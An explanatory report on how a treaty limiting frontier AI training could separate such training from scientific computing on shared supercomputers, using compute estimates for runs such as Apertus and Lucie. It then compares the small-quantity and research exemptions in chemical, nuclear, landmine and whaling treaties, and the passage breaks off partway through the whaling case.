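# Telling frontier AI training apart from scientific computing and small-model work on shared supercomputers

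## What runs on shared supercomputers and what an AI agreement would have to sort out

A shared supercomputer is a very large computer that many research groups use at the same time, usually at a national laboratory, university or publicly funded computing centre. Researchers use it to model the climate, the atomic nucleus, proteins and new materials, and over the past decade they have increasingly used it for machine learning. The chips that speed up this work are the same ones companies use to train large AI models. If governments agreed to limit *frontier training*, which means training general-purpose AI models at or near the largest scale of the day, somebody would have to tell it apart from the other work on these machines.

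In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither the exchange nor the channel would limit training.

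The most complete draft of a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article. This MIRI draft has no official standing, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist, but its definitions are precise enough to test on real machines.

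### The machine and its queue

Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, is a good machine to start with because its operators publish so much about it. Like any supercomputer, it consists of nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,072 nodes with only ordinary processors (CPUs) and 1,792 nodes with one CPU and four accelerators each. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for large numbers of parallel calculations. Perlmutter has 7,168 of them, all NVIDIA A100s. Fast links join the four accelerators inside a node, and a high-speed network joins the nodes. Nobody could train a large model on Perlmutter without this network, which lets one program spread a calculation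 over hundreds of nodes that constantly exchange intermediate results.

To use such a machine, a research group first obtains an *allocation*, a grant of computer time to a named project, usually measured in GPU-hours (one accelerator reserved for one hour). A researcher then submits a *job*, a single program run, to a queue. Scheduling software starts the job when enough nodes are free and records which nodes it used and when it began and ended. Perlmutter's rules cap a job at 48 hours, but this doesn't limit the length of a training run, because a longer calculation can save its state and resume in a new job.

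Most jobs are small. Cankur and colleagues examined 75,703 jobs from March 2025, after removing staff tests, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used their accelerators. About 85 percent of the jobs ran on a single node, for an average of about 55 minutes. The few large jobs used a disproportionate share of the machine.

### What people run on it

NERSC's roadmap of present and future systems (NERSC, 2025) lists simulation, the analysis of experimental data, and AI training and inference as workloads. An agreement on AI would benefit from separating the training of small models from the training of large ones, because they raise very different concerns.

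In a *simulation*, scientists write down the equations that govern a system such as the air, divide space into cells, and have a program update every cell in small time steps. In a typical case from the *Annual Report* for 2025 of GENCI, the public company that supplies France's national supercomputers, a group in Toulouse received 50,000 GPU-hours to reproduce tropical storm gusts, which are too small for today's weather models to represent. *Data analysis* turns raw measurements, such as those from a telescope or particle detector, into results. *Small-model training* often uses the output of simulations. For example, engineers at IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy institute, simulated a hydrogen flame in very fine detail and used the output to train neural networks that improve coarser simulations. *Large-model training* adjusts a model's billions of parameters, which are its internal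 numbers, using huge collections of text or images. French projects have trained language models of up to 15 billion parameters. *Inference* is the use of a finished model, as when biologists run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

Published figures rarely show how much of each kind of work a centre runs. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, reports use of its main research programme by field. Its *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* attributes 35 percent of the programme's 7.6 million node-hours that year to physics, 29 percent to chemistry and materials, 19 percent to earth and environmental science, 7 percent each to life science and to mechanics and engineering, and 2 percent to computer science. NERSC breaks down its total 2024 usage by the government programme that sponsored the work, with 40 percent for basic energy sciences and 20 percent for high-energy physics.

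Such shares are of little use to a verifier, because an hour booked under physics may have gone into a simulation of quarks or into a neural network. Likewise, the 2 percent for computer science doesn't measure how much AI the Swiss machine runs. GENCI does count by method, and reports that AI took 76 percent of the GPU-hours used on the French national machines. That figure leaves out the CPU partitions, where many climate and plasma physicists still work. In 2025, for the first time, more hours went to "AI for Science" than to traditional AI. NERSC has seen a similar shift toward AI. Its staff record which software libraries users load, and Bhimji reports more than 1,000 users of PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for training neural networks, between May and November 2024. A rule that treated all training as suspect would therefore flag a good part of ordinary science.

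### Counting operations

Most proposals to limit training measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The size of a calculation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second.

Two estimates do most of the work. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

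A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token the program uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs roughly four more. The rule is approximate. It ignores some extra work on very long texts, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token one has to count the active part. Take a toy model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text:

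6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The other estimate starts from the computing centre's accounts, and needs no knowledge of the program at all:

ceiling = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

An NVIDIA H100, the MIRI draft's reference accelerator, peaks at 990 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so one H100-hour can yield at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The toy model would need 34 H100-hours at that speed and perhaps 100 in practice, since training programs often run at less than half the peak.

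The ceiling can rule out a large training run, but it cannot show that one took place. A project with 1,000 H100-hours cannot have performed more than 3.6 × 10^21 operations, whatever its members ran. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the point above which GENCI requires a full scientific and technical evaluation, the ceiling on H100s is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, whether the project simulated storms or trained a language model.

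The arithmetic can also go wrong in several ways. A GPU-hour represents different amounts of computation on different chips, and French committees convert some of their GPU-hours into hours on the V100, a much older accelerator. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A group could stay under each project's ceiling by spreading one training run over several allocations, so a verifier would have to add up the hours of related projects.

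### What the MIRI draft would limit

Scher and colleagues define a *training run* as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. They include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings if these update parameters. The limits depend on the size of the run. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

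| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it | H100-hours at peak | Time on 16 H100s at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 2,800 | 7 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | 28,000 | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Ban on any training run | 281,000 | 2 years |

The draft allows for authorised exceptions, but its default limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, four times what the ban would allow. The toy model used about one-eightieth of the compute set as the Monitored Threshold and would need no permission. The middle row matters especially to universities, because many of them adapt published models instead of training their own, and the draft treats any further training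 of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

The counting rule requires a party to count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number in whatever format the program used, whichever is higher. This stops a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers from claiming that each operation counts as only half an operation.

None of this applies to simulation. A climate code calculates changes in temperature, pressure and wind from equations fixed in advance. It does not optimise an AI's parameters, which the draft describes as the weights and biases of a neural network, so even a physicist who tunes a climate model's constants to fit observations is not performing a training run. A simulation could therefore use 10^25 FLOP without breaking any limit.

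Projects that mix simulation with AI training need more care to classify. GENCI describes the work of a professor in Lille who simulates the airflow in a compressor, corrects the simulation with laboratory measurements as it runs, and then trains neural networks on the combined data. Only the last step is a training run under the draft, and it needs no approval as long as it stays below 10^22 FLOP.

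However, Scher and colleagues separately limit the hardware itself. They define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and the parties may keep such clusters only in monitored facilities. Their list of examples ends with "every supercomputer". They set the limit by capacity because no sharp boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The only tests are whether the owner could configure the hardware to train or run AI, and whether there is enough of it.

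Perlmutter far exceeds the limit. At NVIDIA's rating of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100, its accelerators equal about 2,260 H100s, and just 13 of its 1,792 accelerated nodes would exceed the limit. A machine without accelerators can exceed it too. The draft also states the limit as 253,440 in a unit that multiplies speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each number. The CPU partition of the French machine Joliot-Curie has a peak of 12,000 TFLOP/s. If that is a 64-bit figure, as supercomputer ratings normally are, the partition comes to 768,000, about three times the limit.

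The ban applies to an activity but the monitoring applies to hardware, so a national laboratory that has never trained a language model would still come under the monitoring. Exempting scientific supercomputers from the hardware rule would be easy, but it would be a mistake because Perlmutter's accelerators, running at peak, could perform 10^24 operations in a little over five days.

### Two ways to be wrong

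The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". On a shared supercomputer, a verifier can fail by exempting training that the agreement prohibits or by blocking science that it permits.

Scher and colleagues think a missed training run could end in human extinction, because they believe that a single superintelligent system built anywhere would endanger everyone. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year, which would make a missed run of the same size more dangerous every year. Missed runs would be a problem even if the stakes were lower, because rival governments would sign a limit only if they expected to catch each other's violations, and the national laboratories are where a government could most easily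 pass off a training run as research.

Mistakenly blocking permitted science does less harm per mistake, but there would be many more chances to make that mistake. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of the jobs that Cankur and colleagues examined, staff at one centre would have about 750 false alarms to investigate each month. The delay can be serious for researchers because lost time is hard to replace. French allocations run for one year, and the director of the centre that houses Jean Zay, the country's main AI machine, says demand for its newest part is two to three times capacity. A mistaken classification could also expose secrets. Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a run above the Monitored Threshold must give inspectors access to all the training code and data, and must wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects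 some governments to resist verification for this kind of reason, and suggests that reporting should at first apply only to large training runs, to spare smaller users.

Size would settle most cases. A single Perlmutter node running for the full 48 hours at its 16-bit peak performs about 2.2 × 10^20 operations, so a group would have to chain 47 such jobs, over three months, to exceed even the Monitored Threshold. Size therefore clears 85 percent of jobs when each is considered separately. The verifier would still have to assess long chains of jobs and large projects, where a climate model and a language model can use the same number of GPU-hours.

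## How large a language model public supercomputers have trained

In 2025 a group of Swiss researchers trained a language model on a public supercomputer, using almost seven times the computation threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft. They published the model, the code and an account of what went wrong, so the run gives a good idea of what a scientific supercomputer can do when it is used to train AI.

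### Apertus on Alps

The model is called Apertus. Its developers come mainly from the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and from CSCS, which operates the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages.

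Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 modules, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. Training the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of these modules for several months. At most, this was 38 percent of the total, which left the rest to other research groups.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training of the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of six operations per parameter and token gives nearly the same answer:

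6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Their figure is 7 percent higher because they counted each kind of operation separately, including some that the rule leaves out. The difference would matter only for a run very close to a threshold. The smaller model took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so under the MIRI draft it would have needed approval and monitoring but would not have been banned.

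The centre's accounts give a much looser figure. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which could have yielded 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak. The GPUs therefore averaged a little under a third of their peak. The team tried 8-bit numbers on the smaller model and training ran 26 percent faster, but the model's errors grew and they went back to 16-bit. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that the 6 million hours are an underestimate, since they leave out failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. They think a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

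Readers of CSCS's published statistics would not have been able to spot the Apertus training run. The run used 6 million GPU-hours, or 1.5 million node-hours at four GPUs per node. That is ten times the computer science total for the centre's main research programme in 2025, so CSCS must have recorded Apertus elsewhere. Apertus received the time as a grant within the Swiss AI Initiative, a national effort to build open models.

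Grok 4, a frontier model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a September 2025 estimate, or 74 times as much as Apertus. The gap may well have widened since, but companies publish too little to confirm this. Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* that developers of leading models rarely disclose even the number of parameters.

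A model trained with more computation is not necessarily more capable. By the estimate in the MIRI draft, Apertus took more computation than DeepSeek-R1, yet slides that CSCS published in April 2026 describe the first release of Apertus as comparable with Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. That is the developers' own judgement, and a modest one. A limit set in FLOP would have stopped Apertus regardless of its ability.

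### Turning a science machine into a training machine

In a run of this size, one faulty node can halt thousands of GPUs because they wait for one another's results. The Apertus team expected a failure every few hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at CSCS handled these failures with help from NVIDIA and from HPE, which supplied the machine and its network.

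Storage caused some of the worst trouble. The prepared text filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of processes read it at once from a file system shared with other research groups, so training speed varied with those groups' jobs. Staff moved the text to flash storage, which handles many small reads well, and sent the model's saved states to ordinary hard disks, which can handle large files written in one stream.

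The network slowed down as the run grew. HPE and CSCS traced part of the problem to control messages that got stuck behind ordinary traffic, and fixed the software. The team also combined many small exchanges between GPUs into fewer large ones. With these changes, each GPU in a 4,096-GPU run worked about 80 percent as efficiently as in a 32-GPU run.

Other faults came from the operating system, Linux. One bug crashed nodes during long jobs. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the version on Alps still contained it, so CSCS added a workaround to the NVIDIA driver. Linux also filled GPU memory with copies of recently read files, which left too little for the model. To prevent this, a script cleared the copies before each job and checked that at least 90 percent of the memory was free.

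CSCS also set up a separate queue for very large jobs, kept spare nodes ready and raised the time limit to 48 hours. Each job submitted its own successor once it had started properly, so the run appears in the scheduler's records as a chain of very large jobs. At the speed the team reached, one 48-hour job on 4,096 GPUs performs about 2.3 × 10^23 operations, which is 23 times the Monitored Threshold.

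CSCS uses software to divide Alps into separate clusters for machine learning, weather forecasting and general simulation. The machine learning cluster had about 1,500 nodes during the Apertus runs, and staff could enlarge it by relabeling and reconfiguring other nodes, which they did to meet the release deadline. If an agreement exempted "the weather partition" of such a machine, the operator could change which nodes the exemption covered.

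Nobody could have trained Apertus on Alps without the staff noticing. They changed drivers, queues and storage for it, and internet providers alerted them when the project's programs checked so many websites for permission to use their text that the traffic looked like an attack. This is reassuring about a research group that breaks the rules on its own, but it doesn't help against a government whose own laboratory cooperates, because the people best placed to notice would be doing the work.

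The engineering is also less of a barrier for later teams. Preparations began in 2024, and pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, ran from March to early August 2025. Coles and colleagues have since published their solutions, and newer versions of the network software and the NVIDIA driver include several of the fixes. CSCS and the two universities released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 and plan regular updates, so what was an exceptional effort is becoming routine.

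### Lucie and other runs

Smaller language models can be trained without such disruption. Lucie 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from a French consortium, took about three months to train on the newest partition of Jean Zay, which has 1,456 H100s. To measure the model's environmental footprint, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) needed an exact record of the computing it used. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* reports 574,564 H100-hours, which is about 5 percent of the 11.39 million hours that the partition delivers in a year and equivalent to some 260 GPUs running continuously for the three months.

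The two compute estimates for Lucie differ by a factor of about 20. Its training text was about 2.3 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes, so the rule gives 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the Strict Threshold. The GPU-hours give a ceiling of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the Strict Threshold. If the token count and the GPU-hours are both right, the project achieved about 5 percent of the GPUs' peak performance. Restarts, test runs, idle waiting and slow code could all have lowered that figure, and a verifier who saw only the GPU-hours could not tell whether they went to these or to a training run 20 times as large.

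Like Lucie, another language model project had low efficiency. *EngGPT2* (2026), its technical report, gives 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP for 4,000 A100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and related work, which is 8 percent of what the chips could have done at peak.

The table compares Apertus and Lucie with two other models. An international collaboration trained BLOOM, an older model, on Jean Zay in 2022. Marin's training run does not use a public machine, but it shows that a model's size can be misleading. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an open training run on donated computer time, with pre-training due to end on 1 December. The last column assumes six operations per parameter per token, except for the larger Apertus model.

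| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, H100 partition | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10^22 |
| Apertus 8B | Alps | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Marin | Donated computer time | 535 billion, of which 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

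A rule based on the number of parameters would rank BLOOM, Apertus and Marin in the wrong order of training computation. BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters as Apertus 70B but took about one-seventeenth as much computation, because it was trained on far less text. Even the smaller Apertus model took more computation than BLOOM. Marin has over seven times as many parameters as Apertus 70B but will need well under half as much computation, because it uses only 23 billion of them on each token.

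The number of GPUs is no better guide. Interrante-Grant and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used 256 H100s at once to train a 350-million-parameter model on computer code in binary form. Lucie, a model 20 times the size, occupied about as many GPUs on average. The group's prepared data took up only 25 gigabytes. If each token needed at least one byte, a pass through the data took no more than 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and they would have needed 190 passes to reach the Monitored Threshold.

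By contrast, a mid-sized language model crosses that threshold almost as soon as training starts. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a 22-billion-parameter model that covers all 24 official EU languages. A model of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on 76 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text used to train Apertus. Under the MIRI draft, practically every public project to build a general language model would have to apply for approval.

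### How quickly a whole machine could cross the limits

The runs so far show what researchers chose to do with a share of a machine. To find out what the whole machine could do, divide the size of the run by the machine's useful speed:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed × efficiency)

It is reasonable to assume that a skilled team can reach 40 percent efficiency, slightly more than Apertus achieved. At that efficiency, Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s perform 5.8 × 10^17 operations per second. The next table gives the results for Jean Zay, Perlmutter and Alps, based on their 16-bit peak speeds. The last column corresponds to the estimate for Grok 4.

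| Machine | Accelerators | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, H100 partition | 1,456 H100s | 4.8 hours | 2 days | 20 days | 27 years |
| Perlmutter | 7,168 A100s | 3.1 hours | 1.3 days | 13 days | 18 years |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200s | 39 minutes | 6.5 hours | 2.7 days | 3.7 years |

At the efficiency of the Apertus run, all these times would be about a quarter longer. They also assume that nobody else uses the machine, which no centre would accept for long. But a centre could easily spare the time needed to exceed the MIRI draft's limits. At 40 percent efficiency, 10^24 FLOP take about 700,000 H100-hours, only a fifth more than Lucie used. The French consortium stayed far below the Strict Threshold because it used too little text and its GPUs ran too inefficiently. The size of its allocation would hardly have kept it from reaching the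 threshold.

To finish a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in a year at 40 percent efficiency, a centre would need about 40,000 H100s working on nothing else. Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, has roughly a quarter of that. The same calculation works for larger or newer machines, using the number and speed of their accelerators.

How much these machines matter to an agreement therefore depends on where it sets the compute limit. If it banned only training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and above, an inspector could largely ignore Jean Zay and would have years to notice unusual activity on Alps. If the ban started at 10^24 FLOP, Alps could reach the limit in a few days, and the exemption for science would have to work on every machine of this class.

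### Training one model at several centres

Each run described so far stayed within one centre. In October 2026, a team from SURF, the Dutch organisation that runs the Snellius supercomputer, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States reported training one small model across Snellius, LUMI in Finland and Frontier at Oak Ridge (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*). The sites are up to 7,400 kilometres apart, use two makes of accelerator and share neither a file system nor a job queue.

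GPUs training a model together usually exchange results at every step, which would be impractical over such distances. Palanciyan and colleagues instead had each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps. The site then sent its parameter changes to a central server, which averaged the changes from all sites, giving more weight to sites that had processed more text, and returned the updated model. A coordinator assigned each site small blocks of text for a limited time. If a site's job crashed or ended, its unfinished blocks became available to other sites, so the run could continue on whichever machines were available.

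Over 23.8 hours, jobs dropped out four times and the coordinator reclaimed 1.2 percent of the blocks it had assigned, but no block was lost or used twice. Exchanging and saving the model took about 110 seconds per round. In tests on LUMI, this was 32 percent of the time with rounds of 100 steps and 3 percent with rounds of 2,000.

The model was worse than one trained on a single machine. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a comparable run on Snellius alone. A run on only Snellius and LUMI had a perplexity of 37.5. It took nearly 20 hours, while the run on Snellius alone took under six. Palanciyan and colleagues call the method "operational rather than competitive".

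The test was also very small. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, and the reported speeds and times imply about 4 billion tokens, so the run used roughly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, one seven-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold. The sites sent 1.3 gigabytes in each exchange. Apertus 70B takes up about 150 gigabytes, over 100 times as much, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work at that size.

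For a verifier, the quality of the model matters less than the records its training leaves. A project can split training between centres without linking their machines, by training a model at one centre, copying the file and continuing at another. Each centre's scheduler would list only the jobs on its own machine. Researchers already hold time at several centres for ordinary reasons. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic text, acknowledges an allocation on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and two more at the centre that houses Jean Zay.

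Suppose a project obtained 50,000 H100-hours at each of six centres. Each account could contain at most 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the Strict Threshold, but together they could contain up to 1.07 × 10^24, just above it. A verifier would have to add the six accounts together to see that the project could have crossed the threshold.

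## How earlier treaties exempted research and small quantities

Governments have restricted dangerous materials before without closing the laboratories that need them. A toxicologist may still make a few grams of nerve agent, and an army may keep landmines to train the people who clear them. Treaties allow this by exempting small amounts, permitted purposes, or both. Exemptions based on purpose alone have the worst record, and the clearest example is Japan's research whaling, which led to a case before the International Court of Justice.

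### Chemical weapons: a national ceiling and smaller limits below it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and keeps to types and amounts that fit that purpose. The treaty also sets numerical limits for the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1 and which include sarin and mustard gas. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a country to use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For these purposes, the country may hold no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

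Under this ceiling, the rules depend on the site and on how much it makes.

| Site | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | All four | 1 tonne (the national ceiling) | Yes |
| One other facility per country | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
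| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

The small-scale facility also may not have reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or production lines set up to run continuously. An operator who decided to break the limit would first have to rebuild the plant, and inspectors could see the new equipment.

A government must describe a new facility to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 180 days before it opens, and must give the same notice of any change. It sends a forecast before each year and a report afterwards. The report lists how much of each chemical the site made, received, used, shipped and stored, and for what purpose. With these figures an inspector can do a simple sum:

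stock at start + made + received − used − shipped = stock at end

If the measured weight is less than the calculated amount, some of the chemical is missing. At the 10 kg sites, inspectors also check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", so a government can't justify whatever quantity it likes by calling it research.

The exemption for laboratories making less than 100 grams does not cover protective work. A defence laboratory that makes even a gram of nerve agent to test gas masks must declare it, presumably because its work so closely resembles the first steps of a weapons programme. The rules also make some allowance for medicine. Both governments must normally give 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, but for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with diagnostic uses, they need only give notice by the time of the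 transfer.

However, lists go out of date. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the parties first changed the treaty's lists of chemicals in 2019, when they added three chemical families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. For the previous 22 years, the general ban on weapons had covered these substances, but the one-tonne ceiling and declaration requirements had not.

The convention also covers factories that make no listed chemicals. According to UK government guidance (2016), plants making ordinary organic chemicals may have to accept inspections because their equipment is so versatile. The MIRI draft treats supercomputers similarly, for the same reason.

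The ceiling and the limits below it control only the sites that inspectors know about, and finding sites that a government hides is a separate task. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW's staff have reported repeatedly since then that they could not regard its declaration as complete.

### Nuclear material: small amounts that add up

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 36 of its standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a government ask for some material to be exempted. The American regulation on such requests, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, lists as eligible gram quantities in instrument sensors, material in non-nuclear use, and plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238, an isotope unsuitable for bombs.

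Material used for a suitable purpose is exempt only up to a limit. Paragraph 37 lets each country exempt a total of one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, with separate limits for natural uranium and thorium. The IAEA estimates that a bomb might take about eight kilograms of plutonium, so a government could not build one from exempted material alone.

The paragraph uses a conversion to compare materials of different quality. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20 percent counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. One kilogram of plutonium therefore counts the same as 5 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, or 80 kilograms at 5 percent. Nuclear inspectors have used such a formula for half a century, and an agreement on AI faces a similar problem when it adds up operations on 16-bit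 and 8-bit numbers.

Nuclear rules also address the splitting of a large amount into small ones. Under the Holy See's agreement with the IAEA, which follows a standard text, the government must report each location that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium in an early stage of processing. It must also add up all the smaller locations that hold more than one tonne each, and report the sum if it exceeds 10 tonnes. A country with six stores of 2 tonnes each would have to report 12 tonnes. The same rule applied to computing would catch a research project that held moderate accounts at six supercomputing centres. Nuclear export guidelines reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists exempt small shipments only if the total sent to the same country within 12 months stays below the limit.

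The IAEA's worst experience with a small-quantity exemption was with one that covered whole countries. From the 1970s it offered a "small quantities protocol" to countries with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most reporting and inspection. Governments did not even have to send an opening inventory, and the agency had no practical way to check whether a country still qualified.

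In 2005 the IAEA's board called this a weakness and rewrote the protocol. Governments that use the new version have to report their material, accept inspections, and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Governments with an existing or planned facility can no longer use the protocol. The old version also covered only small amounts of material, but under it the agency had given up the means of checking them. An AI agreement that excused any centre claiming to own fewer than 16 H100s would have the same weakness unless someone could visit the centre and count its chips.

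### Exemptions that rest mainly on purpose

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has exempted laboratory and analytical uses since the 1990s. Its parties require suppliers to sell the exempted chemicals at high purity, with a label that restricts them to laboratory use, and in small containers, such as glass ampoules of 10 millilitres or less. These conditions make diversion unattractive. For example, it would be impractical to fill an industrial refrigeration system from ampoules. Governments report the amounts every year, and the parties have removed individual uses from the exemption once laboratories had a substitute, as they did with a test for oil in water.

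The Mine Ban Treaty has a vaguer limit. Article 3 lets a country keep antipersonnel mines for developing and teaching methods of detecting, clearing or destroying them, as long as it keeps no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Governments must report the number every year, but they decide for themselves how many are necessary. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained*, a count by a group that tracks the treaty, found 99 countries that kept no mines and 31 that kept more than 1,000 each, with 143,160 mines kept in total.

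Many of the 99 clear mines or train people to do so, which makes it hard to see why others need thousands. Campaigners have complained for years that some governments keep reporting the same large stock, with no sign of using it in training. In 2019 the parties adopted a plan that asks each government to review its stock annually and destroy the surplus, and some do. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that Angola disposed of its last 511 mines in 2024. Bangladesh and Finland still kept more than 12,000 each.

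Finland was one of five countries that began to withdraw from the treaty in June 2025, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads*. Once a country has left, the treaty no longer restricts its training mines to training. Twelve thousand mines would not defend a long border, but Finland's case shows why the size of an exemption matters even when a government has been honest about why it kept the mines.

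The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits. A country may keep germs and toxins if a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines, justifies the kind and the amount. The convention created no inspectorate, and a government that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly in institutes presented as civilian, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. A limit on quantities might not have helped much, because a few living cells can grow into a large stock within days.

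### Whales killed "for purposes of scientific research"

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to its own citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers the convention. The commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits in advance but cannot block them, and when its members disagree it usually adopts no position.

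In 1982 the IWC voted to suspend commercial whaling. The suspension took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A Japanese official had said in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan later answered that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It argued that collecting data on whale stocks was the sensible response, because the IWC had justified the suspension by a lack of such data.

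Japan began a second programme, JARPA II, in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing the first. It raised the annual target for minke whales from 400 to 850, give or take 10 percent, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The programme, which had no end date, aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the method for managing minke whales. As the convention permits, Japan sold the meat to help pay for the research.

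Australia sued Japan in 2010 and asked the judges to adopt a four-part definition of scientific research, which included peer review and a rule that scientists may kill whales only if no other method would work. For most of the case, Japan argued that the court could intervene only against a decision that was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith.

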